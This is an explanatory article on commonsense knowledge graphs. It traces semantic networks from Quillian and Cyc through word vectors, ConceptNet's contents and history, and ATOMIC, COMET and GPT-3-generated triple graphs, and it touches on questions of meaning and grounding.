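# Commonsense knowledge graphs and machine understanding of meaning

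## Semantic networks, word vectors and the question of meaning

A commonsense knowledge graph represents statements about everyday life as labelled links between words or phrases. A link labelled UsedFor might run from "net" to "catching fish", and one labelled HasA from "dog" to "tail". ConceptNet, the best known of these graphs, grew out of a project that began in 1999 and gathered everyday facts from online volunteers. Engineers build such graphs to give programs some of the knowledge that people take for granted in conversation. The graphs also bear on an older question in philosophy and psychology, because each is a concrete version of the idea that a word gets its meaning from its connections with other words, and one that can be inspected.

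A commonsense knowledge graph stores knowledge as triples, or edges, each made up of a start term, a relation label and an end term, as in (dog, HasA, tail). Triples that share a term are connected, so (dog, HasA, tail) and (dog, IsA, animal) are linked through "dog". With enough triples, they form a network in which one can follow long chains of links from any starting word.

### What nobody writes down

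Commonsense knowledge is what nearly everyone expects everyone else to know about everyday life, and so rarely says. The survey *Natural Language Processing with Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) similarly distinguishes it from the facts about words in dictionaries and the facts about notable things in encyclopedias, and says it usually goes unstated because most people find it obvious. Douglas Lenat's *CYC* (1995), an account of the project Lenat started in 1984 to write common sense down by hand, gives several examples: nobody eats while asleep; when you meet someone, you can normally see their nose but not their heart; and a lump of peanut butter cut in half makes two lumps, but half a table is not a table. Another example, from MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), is that an apple falls if you let go of it.

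Neither textbooks nor books for small children state these commonsense facts. Lenat observed that saying one aloud to another adult would probably confuse or insult them. Programs therefore have trouble learning common sense by reading, because the most widely shared knowledge is the least likely to be written down.

The gap shows up in ordinary sentences. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same. Readers get this right because they know something about police and demonstrators. Translation raises the same difficulty. Japanese has no single word for liquid water, and uses different words for cold and hot water. If an English text says that Mary poured water into the kettle and later poured the water into her teacup, the translator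 has to choose a word for cold water the first time and a word for hot water the second, even though the text never mentions the temperature.

### Nodes and labelled links

The usual way of storing commonsense knowledge as a graph descends from the semantic network, in which nodes stand for concepts and labelled links for the relations between them. Richard Richens used such a network for machine translation in 1956, but the version that shaped psychology and artificial intelligence came from M. Ross Quillian's dissertation *Semantic Memory* (1966), which most readers met through a paper drawn from it in a 1968 collection edited by Marvin Minsky. Quillian wanted a format for word meanings that would let a computer answer questions nobody had anticipated when the information was entered. A store of plain sentences could return a sentence that happened to contain the answer, but it could not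 in general infer one.

In Quillian's network, each meaning of a word has exactly one main node, called its type node, so "plant", with three senses, has three. Each type node leads to a small diagram of the definition. The words in that diagram are token nodes, and each points to its own type node elsewhere in the network. The definition of "food", for example, uses tokens of "live", "meal" and "drink", each of which leads to a definition made of further tokens. Links within a diagram are labelled because the order and manner in which the words combine matter as much as the words themselves.

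For Quillian, a whole concept consists of everything you can reach by starting at its type node and following links until you find nothing new, together with all the relations met on the way. This is like looking up a word in the dictionary, then every word in its definition, then every word in those definitions, and keeping track of how they all fit together. No concept in this network is primitive. Each is a configuration of others, and following the links may lead back to the starting node.

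A program compared two words by tracing paths outward from both until they met, then turning the paths into English. The paths from "cry" and "comfort" met at "sad", because one sense of crying is making a sad sound and one sense of comforting is making somebody less sad. The program found this connection although nobody had entered a statement relating the two words.

After Allan Collins and Quillian turned the model into a testable theory of human memory (1969), a simpler, hierarchical arrangement became the standard illustration. Three levels are enough to show how it works.

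| Node | Facts stored there | Link upward |
|---|---|---|
| animal | has skin, can move | none |
| bird | has wings, has feathers, can fly | IsA animal |
| canary | is yellow, can sing | IsA bird |

The fact that a canary has skin is not in the table. A program can infer it by following IsA links from "canary" to "bird" and from "bird" to "animal", where the fact about skin is stored. This is called property inheritance, and it avoids repeating facts, because a new kind of bird needs only one link to "bird" to inherit wings, feathers and skin. Exceptions have to be stored separately. *A Description of Semantic Networks*, a textbook chapter, uses the example of the ostrich, whose node includes the fact that it cannot fly. A program that starts at "ostrich" finds this fact before it reaches "bird", so it doesn't apply the general fact that birds can fly.

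Collins and Quillian reasoned that if people store facts this way, each IsA link should take time to cross. "A canary can sing" needs no crossing and "A canary has skin" needs two, so people should confirm the first sentence faster. They did. But Rogers and McClelland, who review this work in a 2003 draft of a book on how people store and use knowledge about things, count the theory's key predictions among those that later experiments did not bear out. How typical a property is, and how often people meet it, also affect the speed, and when experimenters control for such things the advantage of specific facts can vanish. Worse for the hierarchy, Lance Rips and colleagues found in 1973 that people confirm that a chicken is an animal faster than they confirm that it is a bird, although "bird" ought to be closer. Some evidence does point the other way. Patients with semantic dementia, a disease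 that gradually destroys knowledge of what things are, tend to lose "can sing" before "has skin", which is roughly what you would expect if general facts sat in a more secure place than specific ones. (Rogers and McClelland think that a network which learns by gradual adjustment, with no explicit tree in it, explains this too.)

So the tree is a doubtful model of how people retrieve facts. It has worked well enough for storing them in a computer, and the IsA link is still standard in commonsense graphs.

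### Cyc and predicate logic

Lenat's project, Cyc, began from the same diagnosis and ended up with a different format. Predicate logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, can express the whole canary argument:

$$\forall x\,(\text{Canary}(x)\to\text{Bird}(x)),\quad \forall x\,(\text{Bird}(x)\to\text{Animal}(x)),\quad \forall x\,(\text{Animal}(x)\to\text{HasSkin}(x))$$

From these and Canary(Tweetie) it follows that Tweetie has skin. So far logic offers nothing that the links do not. The difference appears with statements that will not fit between two nodes. Cyc started out with a "frame-and-slot" language, in which each concept has a list of attributes and values, much as a node has labelled links, and Lenat reports where this became awkward. "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" relates three things. "Every married person married someone" needs the quantifiers "every" and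 "some":

$$\forall x\,(\text{Married}(x)\to\exists y\,\text{MarriedTo}(x,y))$$

Triples are also poorly suited to statements about what somebody believes or wants, statements about other statements, and statements that hold only in a certain setting. One can force some complex statements into triples, for example by creating a node for the fact that Austin is between two other cities and linking all three places to it, but the result is hard to read and harder to write. Cyc moved to predicate logic with extensions.

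Cyc also had to handle common sense that is usually but not always true. For example, you can normally see a person's nose and not their heart, but during heart surgery you can see the heart and may not see the nose. In strict logic, "all birds fly" and "ostriches do not fly" contradict each other if any ostrich exists. Cyc's builders first attached a numerical certainty to each assertion, but gave that up because dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. In the later system, an assertion holds by default within one or more named contexts, and the program weighs arguments for and against a conclusion.

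This precision was expensive. By 1995 Cyc had taken about a person-century of work and held roughly a million hand-entered axioms about some 100,000 concepts. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or nearly $7 an assertion. It judges that the project failed because the system never began to learn by reading, as Lenat had expected it would after enough hand-coding. Commonsense graphs are cheaper to build, since anyone can write (lemon, HasProperty, sour) but very few people can write good axioms in an extended predicate calculus. *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* (2020) contrasts Cyc, a proprietary system that standardises common sense for efficient logical reasoning, with ConceptNet, which is free and suits inference over ordinary text.

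### Words as numbers

A quite different approach needs no one to write any facts at all. A word vector is a list of numbers standing for a word, placed so that related words lie close together, and a program can work the numbers out from the company that words keep in text. The slogan is the linguist J. R. Firth's, from 1957: "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Suppose we go through a pile of documents and count how often three words occur near some others (these counts are made up):

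| | near "sour" | near "squeeze" | near "engine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| lemon | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| lime | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| truck | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Each row is already a crude word vector. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is close to 1 when two words keep the same company in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. Here it comes to about 0.995 for "lemon" and "lime" and 0.16 for "lemon" and "truck". Real systems use enormous amounts of text and squeeze the result into a few hundred numbers per word, but the principle is this one. The single count for "lemon" near "engine" is there because an unreliable car is also a lemon, and a word vector of this simple kind lumps the car in with the fruit.

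The 0.995 similarity doesn't show whether a lime is a kind of lemon, a part of a lemon, or a different fruit that people use in similar ways. The vectors for "hot" and "cold" also lie close together because the words appear in very similar contexts, even though they are opposites. An edge in a graph is labeled with the relation between two things. However, the vectors cover every word that appears often enough in the text, while a graph covers only what somebody thought to enter.

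A language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or a missing one. It computes a vector for each word based on the surrounding words, so "lemon" gets a different vector next to "tea" than next to "dealership".

A graph neural network does something similar with a graph instead of running text. It keeps a list of numbers for each node and repeatedly updates them using the numbers of that node's neighbours, often treating each relation label differently. After one round, the numbers for "lemon" reflect "sour" and "fruit", and after two they also reflect whatever "sour" and "fruit" link to. This is rather like Quillian's tracing process, stopped after a few steps.

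In 1995 Lenat was sure that statistics and word frequency would never be enough to interpret the sentence about the police and the demonstrators. He was wrong, as language models now handle such sentences routinely. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) lists machine translation, speech understanding, and spelling and grammar correction among the original uses of Cyc in which there have been great strides. The paper leaves open how far a system can get without everyday commonsense knowledge. Perhaps the models learned that knowledge from text, even though Lenat complained that text leaves it unstated, or perhaps the tasks needed less of it than he thought.

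### A program that has never met a lemon

Suppose a program holds every edge anyone could write about "lemon", including (lemon, IsA, fruit), (lemon, HasProperty, sour), (lemon, UsedFor, making lemonade) and thousands more. It also has equally complete sets of edges for "fruit", "sour" and "lemonade". It has no camera, tongue or hands, and has never perceived a lemon. Does it know what "lemon" means?

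That depends on what the program might be missing, and there are at least three candidates. One is knowledge of how "lemon" relates to other words. Philosophers call this conceptual role, meaning the part a concept plays in a thinker's inferences and its relations to other concepts. If you hear that there is lemon in the tea, you conclude that the tea will taste sour and that adding milk would be a mistake. Of the three candidates, this is the one the program comes closest to having, but it still falls short. Edges do nothing until some procedure draws conclusions from them, and Lenat's awkward cases suggest that some of what we know about lemons can't be expressed as links between two concepts.

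A semantic network also lacks a link between its node "lemon" and lemons themselves. The referent of a word or an internal state is the thing in the world that it is about, in this case a yellow citrus fruit. When you or I look at the node, we supply the link ourselves, having learned English among people who buy and eat lemons. The person who built a network by Quillian's method did the same, and Quillian acknowledged that this coder worked partly from a dictionary and partly from common knowledge. Referential grounding is a connection between a representation and its referent that does not depend on such an outside interpreter. The network does not have this connection, because the edges from "lemon" lead only to other nodes. Stevan Harnad made this the centre of a famous objection in 1990.

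The program may also lack acquaintance with sourness. It stores the word "sour" and the information that vinegar is sour too, but it has never tasted anything sour. Sensorimotor grounding connects a representation to perception or bodily action, such as the taste of the juice or the way a hand closes around the fruit. Quillian speculated that a network could in principle serve perception as well as language. To recognise objects, it would need additional links from sensed properties back to the names of things, and a processor to use them. He did not build such a system.

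These can occur separately. A botanist born with no sense of taste may know all there is to know about citrus and recognize a lemon across a field, but have no acquaintance with sourness. A toddler who has just bitten into a lemon wedge has that acquaintance but very little of the conceptual role. A machine that uses a camera to sort lemons from limes responds reliably to actual lemons, which is at least the beginnings of a link to them, but it stores nothing about lemonade.

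People who think meaning is conceptual role say that a program could grasp the meaning of "lemon" without touching one, provided that the edges in its graph are rich enough and it reasons with them properly. Others say that the edges aren't about anything unless something links them to the fruit. Acquaintance, or direct experience of what a word describes, is a harder case because its importance seems to vary from word to word. Understanding "mortgage" doesn't seem to require any characteristic sensation, but the sensation seems to be most of what there is to understand about "sour".

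## What ConceptNet stores

ConceptNet stores more about each edge than its start term, relation and end term. The project's home page, *An open, multilingual knowledge graph*, shows one complete sample edge, which records that people use an example to explain something.

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| start | the English term "example" |
| relation | UsedFor |
| end | the English term "explain" |
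| surface text | the original sentence, in ordinary words |
| source, contributor | the project that collected the statement and the person who entered it |
| dataset | the body of data to which the edge belongs |
| licence | the terms on which others may copy it |
| weight | a number for how much the edge should count |

The top three rows make up the triple. The others show where it came from and how far to trust it. The weight is the hardest of these to interpret. According to ConceptNet's documentation, each source sets it to show how important and informative the edge should be. Among edges entered by volunteers, the weight mostly rises with the number of people who entered the same thing. In ConceptNet's list of these edges, (leather, IsA, a material) has seven contributors and a weight of 4.9, while (watching a film, Causes, dizzyness) [sic] has one contributor and a weight of 1.0.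 The weight is not a probability or a simple count of contributors, since one edge with a single named contributor has a weight of 2.0.

### From volunteers' sentences to triples

The volunteers were taking part in Open Mind Common Sense, which began at the MIT Media Lab in 1999. In the talk *ConceptNet in Context* (Speer, 2020), Robyn Speer, ConceptNet's long-time lead developer, gives the example that motivated the project, in which someone who types "my cat is sick" into a search engine wants a vet nearby. Cyc had hired experts to write such knowledge in logic, whereas Open Mind Common Sense asked the public to write it in English, on the reasoning that everyone has it, including children.

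The Open Mind Common Sense website opened in 2000 with thirty activities, many of them sentences to complete, such as "A knife is used for ...". By 2004 more than 14,000 people had typed in over 700,000 sentences. Anyone who fills in "The effect of ... is ..." has already split the statement into a start term, a relation and an end term, so a fairly simple program can extract them.

Liu and Singh (2004) describe that program in *ConceptNet*. It used about fifty extraction rules, each a pattern of words with gaps, to turn sentences into triples. "A lime is a sour fruit" gave both (lime, IsA, fruit) and (lime, PropertyOf, sour), where PropertyOf is the older name for HasProperty. A sentence that fitted no pattern could still be stored as a generic association between two terms, under a label that later became RelatedTo. The program then corrected spelling, removed words like "a" and "the",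 and reduced "apples" to "apple" and "were" to "be", so that different people's versions of a statement would match.

In the last stage, which Liu and Singh call relaxation, the program merged duplicates, counted them, and added edges that nobody had entered. If apples, bananas and peaches are all fruit and all sweet, it added (fruit, PropertyOf, sweet). This reverses the property inheritance in the canary example, since the fact moves from particular kinds to the general one. If lemons then inherited the property from fruit, they would wrongly be classed as sweet. Liu and Singh knew that such edges are usually true, but not always. They counted inferred statements separately from entered ones, and their software gave the inferred ones less weight.

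The resulting graph had 1.6 million edges between some 300,000 nodes, with twenty relations. About 1.25 million of those edges were generic connections that did not specify how two things were related, such as the one between "wedding dress" and "veil". Liu and Singh wanted these because their goal was a tool for guessing a text's topic or mood, and loose associations are good for that. Of the 400,000 or so edges with a specific relation, more than half concerned what things can do or what people use them for. Only 17,000 concerned causes and effects.

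In a 2002 study, judges rated a sample of the volunteers' sentences and found 75% largely true and 84% the sort of thing a person would know by high school. Later, five judges looked up concepts of their own choosing in an early version of the graph, and about one in nine was missing. Liu and Singh doubted how much such ratings show, because people asked for examples of common sense think of the most obvious ones.

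Repetition is another kind of evidence, but only a tenth of the 1.6 million edges came from two or more sentences. Nearly everyone would agree that a dentist can pull a tooth, but few people will think of typing it, and those who do will phrase it differently. *ConceptNet 3* (Havasi, Speer and Alonso, 2007) gave each statement a score that started at 1 and rose by a point each time another person independently entered it. Users could also vote a statement up or down. The most repeated English statement was "Dogs are a kind of animal", entered by 101 people. In a sister project in Brazil, 318 people entered the Portuguese for "People sleep when they are tired". Contributors to the Brazilian site probably entered the same statement more often because it accepted only fill-in sentences.

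ConceptNet 3 also stored negative statements, such as that people don't want to be hurt. These made up 1.8% of its English statements. Later versions express such statements with relations like NotDesires and NotCapableOf.

### Mostly a dictionary

The version of ConceptNet that most researchers have used since 2017 is much larger than earlier versions and rather different from them. *Representing General Relational Knowledge in ConceptNet 5* (Speer and Havasi, 2012) introduced ConceptNet 5, which set out to cover general knowledge and the ways people express it in language. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2017) describes the version that became standard, which has over 21 million edges and over 8 million nodes. About 1.5 million of the nodes are English, and 83 languages have at least 10,000 nodes each.

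Of those 21 million edges, 18.1 million come from Wiktionary, the dictionary that volunteers write online. Everything else has to fit into the remaining seventh or so:

- the sentences from Open Mind Common Sense and its sister projects;
- facts from games such as Verbosity, in which one player gives clues to a word and another guesses it;
- WordNet, a database of English word senses built at Princeton, with its counterparts in other languages;
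- a Japanese dictionary;
- part of DBpedia, which extracts facts from the summary boxes in Wikipedia articles;
- the hierarchy of kinds from OpenCyc, the free portion of Lenat's project.

To combine all this in one graph, Speer and colleagues fitted it to 36 core relations, which apply in any language. For example, a Brazilian's statement that food is for eating gets the same UsedFor label as an English speaker's. Seven of the relations, including Synonym and Antonym, are symmetric, so the order of the terms doesn't matter.

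*A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base*, by Ke Shen and Mayank Kejriwal, reports how often each relation occurs in 4 million triples drawn at random from ConceptNet 5.7, excluding links to web pages. Their software crashed on larger samples. Some of their counts are below.

| Relation | Meaning | Triples in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| RelatedTo | some positive connection, of unknown kind | 1,501,359 |
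| Synonym | very similar in meaning, translations included | 1,101,134 |
| FormOf | an inflected form of a word | 630,914 |
| HasContext | a word used in some field, topic or dialect | 133,035 |
| IsA | a kind or an instance of something | 100,451 |
| UsedFor | what something is for | 13,212 |
| PartOf | a part of something | 7,048 |
| AtLocation | where something is typically found | 4,497 |
| Causes | one event typically brings about another | 3,705 |
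| HasProperty | what something is like | 3,573 |
| CapableOf | what something can typically do | 2,146 |

The top three rows make up 81% of the sample. The sixteen relations that look most like common sense as Lenat meant it account for about 77,000 triples, or 2%. They cover parts, materials, properties, uses, places, abilities, causes, wants, goals, and the steps in an event.

ConceptNet's 21 million edges are therefore mainly a multilingual dictionary, with a commonsense graph inside it. The small size of that graph matters less for common words, because the 2% is concentrated on them. Speer and colleagues observe that relations with a specific meaning, like UsedFor, tend to connect common words, while rarer words have only general ones, like Synonym and RelatedTo. The entry for "bicycle" includes a lot of what the volunteers wrote, but the entry for an obscure word may show only that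 it is related to another word. If a term's meaning comes from its place in a web of relations, ConceptNet captures very little of the meaning of most of its terms.

ConceptNet also has few links per term. Shen and Kejriwal's counts work out at about 1.2 triples per distinct term, compared with about 18 in a benchmark extract from Freebase, a general collection of facts, and 3.5 in one from WordNet. The comparison is a little unfair, since people who build benchmarks pick well-connected entries. Still, long chains of links of the kind Quillian had in mind depend heavily on the minority of terms that have many neighbours. In the sample, the most common start term is "person".

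### One node for "lead"

ConceptNet mostly uses one node for all the meanings of a word, whereas Quillian gave each meaning its own node. The metal, the front position in a race and the strap on a dog's collar all share the node for "lead". Its identifier is `/c/en/lead`, where `c` marks a concept and `en` marks English. Anything a volunteer wrote about a "lemon" in the sense of an unreliable car would likewise be attached to the same node as the fruit.

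Speer and colleagues deliberately chose not to separate word senses. Text doesn't come with its senses marked, so a program that reads "lead" in a sentence can go straight to `/c/en/lead`, whereas a graph with separate senses would require it to identify the right one first. Ordinary word vectors also combine senses, which makes them easier to use with ConceptNet. The drawback is that a program following edges can enter a node through one meaning and leave through another, with nothing to mark the switch. Where a source gives the part of speech, the node can have a more specific version, so that `/c/en/lead/n` covers only the nouns. This separates the metal from the verb, but not from the dog's leash.

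Inflected forms raised a similar question, and here the project changed its mind. ConceptNet 3 cut words down to their stems and put the stems in alphabetical order, so that "an endangered species of plant" became "endang plant speci", and any phrase that came out the same belonged to the same concept. Up to version 5.4 English words still had to be in their base form, which turned "United States" into "unite state". Version 5.5 keeps words as people write them, and connects the forms with edges:

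- (car, UsedFor, driving)
- (driving, FormOf, drive)
- (drive, HasPrerequisite, have license)

A program can still get from "car" to "have license", but it now needs the middle edge because "driving" and "drive" are no longer a single node. This is why FormOf is so common in the counts above. It also means that users have to match the graph's wording. In an example from Speer's talk, a program looking for "recyclable materials" with an exact search misses the edge from "glass" to "recycled".

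Version 5.7, released in April 2019, distinguishes word senses more finely. A node can include a topic as well as a part of speech, along with the name of the resource the distinction comes from (Speer, 2021). For example, `/c/en/sense/n/wn/communication` is the noun "sense" in the area that WordNet labels "communication". ConceptNet's *future* page lists "hereafter" as a synonym for the time sense and "future tense" for the communication sense.

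Each resource keeps its own senses, and some of them surely duplicate each other. Speer did not merge them, arguing that no list of word senses is generally accepted and that people don't even agree on what makes two senses different. This is a problem for treating nodes as concepts, because it leaves open how many concepts a given word has. The improvement also applies only to data whose source already distinguished senses. Much of what the volunteers typed is still attached to plain, ambiguous words, and this data contains most of the common sense.

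### How far the relations differ

Shen and Kejriwal tested how distinct ConceptNet's 36 relations are in practice. Their sample has 49 because it also includes the negative relations and some that come straight from DBpedia, such as the one between a country and its capital.

The overlap between two relations can be measured as the number of start terms they share divided by the number found in either, which gives a score from 0 (none shared) to 1 (all shared). UsedFor overlaps most with AtLocation, at 0.112, presumably because both are mostly about objects. The highest score, 0.215, is for HasPrerequisite and HasLastSubevent, both of which start from things people do. All these scores are low, partly because each volunteer gives one fact about a term and then moves on to another.

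For a finer comparison, Shen and Kejriwal used software that gives every term a vector, and adjusts the vectors so that each relation corresponds roughly to a fixed step from start term to end term. If $n$ triples have a given relation, its average step is

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-x_i),$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the vectors of the start and end terms of the $i$-th triple. Two relations are alike if their average steps point the same way.

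On this measure, Desires came out close to NotDesires, UsedFor to NotUsedFor, and Synonym to Antonym. When Shen and Kejriwal plotted the first pair in two dimensions, the steps for things people want and things they don't want overlapped. A classifier trained on labelled examples could tell them apart 76% of the time, against about 50% for guessing. They interpret this as showing that negation in common sense doesn't behave as it does in logic, where a set and its complement have nothing in common. I would attribute the result mainly to the method. "Be loved" and "be hurt" are both things that happen to people and that people have feelings about, so vectors built from a term's connections should put them near each other, just as vectors built from text put "hot" near "cold". In the graph itself, only 16 pairs of terms have both relations.

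They also split the HasContext triples into 20 groups by the direction of the step. Several groups had an obvious theme, including chemistry, medicine, mathematics and physics. One mixed computing with slang, and others had no theme they could name. They concluded that there are at least 20 kinds of context in common sense. The number is shaky because 20 was the setting that scored best on their measures of how well the groups hold together, and they judged the themes from five triples per group. The themes also look a lot like the subject labels in a dictionary, as you'd expect if most HasContext edges come from Wiktionary. Chemistry is not something nearly everyone is expected to know about everyday life, so it doesn't seem like common sense.

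### Upkeep

Speer's list of release posts dates version 5.5 to November 2016, 5.6 to April 2018 and 5.7 to a year later. At the time of 5.7, the website and public API together answered more than 250,000 queries a day. Version 5.8, released in May 2020, is the latest. It separated Indonesian from Malay, filtered out some offensive word associations, and replaced the 2016 French and German Wiktionary data with 2020 data. The English data could not be updated because Wiktionary's editors had changed the layout of their entries and ConceptNet's software could no longer read them. ConceptNet remains vulnerable to such changes because it takes most of its edges from Wiktionary.

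Speer worked at Luminoso, a text-analysis company that Speer and Catherine Havasi had founded with colleagues in 2010. On 16 April 2021 Speer announced leaving the company and no longer being able to update that copy of the site, but wrote that ConceptNet would continue and gave a new address for news. There has been little activity since. Speer last edited the home page of the ConceptNet documentation in May 2021. The *ConceptNet* entry on ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, dates the last code change to January 2023 and showed 42 unresolved issues in autumn 2024.

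It is less clear whether the public service still works. API Evangelist's *ConceptNet* (2026), a profile scored in July, lists the API and its documentation, but a program compiles these profiles from public material, so a listing does not prove that the server still responds. Anyone starting a project now would do better to download the data, as Speer recommended in 2020 to people who only needed the edges.

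Researchers still use ConceptNet. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, a September 2026 paper on getting programs to judge whether one sentence follows from another, takes its background knowledge from version 5.7, which was by then more than seven years old. Age probably matters less here than it would for a graph of current affairs, because everyday facts, such as that nets catch fish, rarely change. The researchers filtered the graph before using it. They kept only the English edges, dropped the DBpedia relations and the links to web pages, and limited each heavily connected node to its best 64 neighbours. This limit was meant to keep a word like "man" from appearing in every subgraph, the small part of the graph that a program retrieves for a particular problem.

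## Graphs of events, and graphs written by language models

If you hear that Alex paid Sam a compliment, you can guess why Alex did it, how Sam felt and what Sam probably said next. In *ATOMIC*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) estimated that only about 1% of ConceptNet's triples concern causes, motives and consequences like these. They built a separate graph for such knowledge, also named ATOMIC.

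### From an event to its causes and effects

The start term of an ATOMIC triple is an event in which variables stand in for the people, such as "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment". Nine relations lead from the event to what probably came before it, goes with it or follows it. An x at the front of a relation's name marks an inference about PersonX, and an o marks one about anybody else. The compliment has these:

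| Relation | What it records | Answer for the compliment |
|---|---|---|
| xIntent | why X did it | X wanted to be nice |
| xAttr | how others would describe X | flattering, caring |
| xReact | how X feels afterwards | good |
| xWant | what X wants to do next | chat with Y |
| oReact | how others feel | Y feels flattered |
| oEffect | what happens to others | Y smiles |
| oWant | what others want to do next | compliment X back |

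The event "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee" illustrates the two remaining relations. Under xNeed, X first has to put the coffee in the filter, and under xEffect, X gets thanked. The o relations also cover people the event doesn't mention. For example, after "PersonX calls the police", others want to dispatch some officers.

Sap and colleagues took about 24,000 common events from stories, books, idioms and lists of frequent word sequences. For each event and relation, up to three paid workers each wrote up to four answers in their own words, producing 877,000 triples. Other workers judged 86% of a sample valid. Because the answers are likely rather than certain, the graph can keep alternatives, such as that someone who drinks coffee may have brewed it or bought it. ConceptNet contains only a quarter of the events and 0% to 7% of the triples, depending on the kind of inference.

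ATOMIC comes closer than ConceptNet to recording conceptual role, since its edges are conclusions that people draw, whereas nothing in particular follows from a ConceptNet edge such as RelatedTo. But ATOMIC's inferences rarely go beyond one step. Only 47,000 of its 310,000 or so phrases occur more than once, so a program cannot chain from the other 85% to a further conclusion the way Quillian's could.

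### ATOMIC 2020

The enlarged version, ATOMIC 2020, has 1.33 million triples and 23 relations. Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) sort the relations into three groups in *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*.

| Group | Relations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 9 | (X runs out of steam, xWant, to get some energy) |
| Physical | 7 | (bread, MadeUpOf, dough) |
| Events | 7 | (X runs out of steam, HinderedBy, drinks too much coffee) |

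HinderedBy, with over 100,000 triples, records what could stop something from happening, such as an allergy that keeps somebody from adopting a cat. Cyc's builders needed contexts and competing arguments to handle exceptions like this, but in HinderedBy each one is only a phrase that a worker wrote.

Much of the physical group comes from ConceptNet, but Hwang and colleagues kept only 172,000 of ConceptNet's 3.4 million English triples. They discarded triples with a weight of 0.5 or less, which a pilot test had found unreliable. They also dropped synonyms, RelatedTo and most IsA links, because language models already handled these relations well and they wanted a graph of what the models could not yet express.

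To compare accuracy, they drew 3,000 random triples from each of several graphs and had three workers rate each triple. The workers accepted 91.3% of the triples from ATOMIC 2020, 88.5% from the original ATOMIC and 88.6% from ConceptNet. The ConceptNet figure covers only the commonsense part that the volunteers wrote and excludes its dictionary entries. The workers accepted 41.7% of the triples from a fourth graph, TransOMCS, which a program had extracted from web text.

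ATOMIC 2020 and ConceptNet are less than three points apart overall, but they differ more on some relations. ATOMIC 2020 did better on what things can do (93.9% against 84.4%) and worse on what people use them for (82.3% against 96.3%). One reason for the lower score on uses is that Hwang and colleagues asked workers for creative uses as well as ordinary ones, and raters tended to call the creative ones, such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat, far-fetched.

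Even the larger graph contains just under half of ConceptNet's commonsense part. Hwang and colleagues concluded that no handmade graph will ever cover everyday life, and that such graphs are better used to train a model that can fill in the rest.

### COMET: completing triples with a language model

That method already existed. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, turned a language model into a generator of triples in four steps:

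1. Start with a model that has already learned from a large amount of ordinary text. They used GPT, an early OpenAI model.
2. Write each triple in the graph as a string of words: "take a nap", then "causes", then "have energy".
3. Give the model the start term and the relation, and adjust it until it assigns a high probability to the end term.
4. Give it a new start term with a relation, and let it write the end term word by word.

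The quantity that step 3 makes as small as possible is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t}\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $t$ runs over the words of the end term only. Each word adds nothing if the model was certain of it and a lot if the model thought it unlikely.

When COMET gave only its single best answer, human judges accepted 91.7% of the triples it produced after training on ConceptNet and 77.5% after training on ATOMIC. They accepted 86.2% of people's own answers for ATOMIC. When COMET gave ten answers to each ATOMIC prompt, its rate fell to about 56%. COMET's mistakes include (dust, AtLocation, fridge) and (finger, AtLocation, your finger).

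The ConceptNet training data contained only one fact about mangoes, that people use them for salsa, but COMET correctly completed the new triple (mango, IsA, ...) with "fruit". Bosselut and colleagues also trained an identical network on the graph alone, and it answered "spice", which is a sensible guess if all you know about mangoes is that they go into salsa. COMET must therefore have learned "fruit" from the text it was trained on before the graph.

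The network without text still scored 83.5% on ConceptNet, but only 36% of the triples it produced were new, and the rest repeated the training data. For COMET, 59% were new.

Hwang and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which no start term appeared in both the training and the test data. GPT-2 XL, a larger successor to GPT, gave acceptable answers to 36.6% of prompts from ATOMIC 2020 with no training on a graph, and to 72.5% after training on the graph. Because the graph training did not include the tested start terms, everything the model had learned about them came from text. Hwang and colleagues therefore suggest that COMET's training may teach less new knowledge than it seems to, and may mainly provide an "interface" through which a model can express what it already encodes.

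GPT-3's results fit this reading. It scored 73.0% with a few examples in its prompt and no training on the graph, though it was also over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 XL. The reading is probably too strong for some relations. A model might learn from 100,000 HinderedBy triples what kinds of things generally hinder people, and apply that to events outside those triples.

### Having the model write the graph

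If much of the knowledge is already in the model, people don't need to write the triples. West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, had GPT-3 write an ATOMIC-style graph. They gave it events from ATOMIC 2020, ten at a time from a pool of 100, and had it continue the list. This produced 165,000 new events, compared with 6,200 in the human-written graph. For each event and each of seven relations, they then gave a smaller version of GPT-3 ten worked examples and had it write ten inferences. Removing duplicates left 6.46 million triples. They put the cost at about $6,000, versus $40,000 for the equivalent part of ATOMIC 2020.

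Raters accepted 78.5% of these triples, fewer than the 86.8% they accepted from people. To weed out the bad ones, West and colleagues collected human verdicts on 10,000 of the triples and trained a second, much smaller model on them as a critic. The filtered graph is then a sample from

$$P(x)\propto P_{\text{GPT-3}}(x\mid\text{prompt})\cdot A(x),$$

where $A(x)$ is 1 if the critic accepts triple $x$ and 0 if it does not. A stricter critic leaves fewer but better triples:

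| Graph (seven relations) | Triples | Accepted by raters |
|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020, written by people | 0.6 million | 86.8% |
| GPT-3, no filter | 6.5 million | 78.5% |
| GPT-3, light filter | 5.1 million | 88.4% |
| GPT-3, strictest filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% |

Some rejected triples contradicted themselves, such as one in which X cannot find his shirt and as a result is wearing a shirt. Others started with an absurd event, such as having a fire in the bath.

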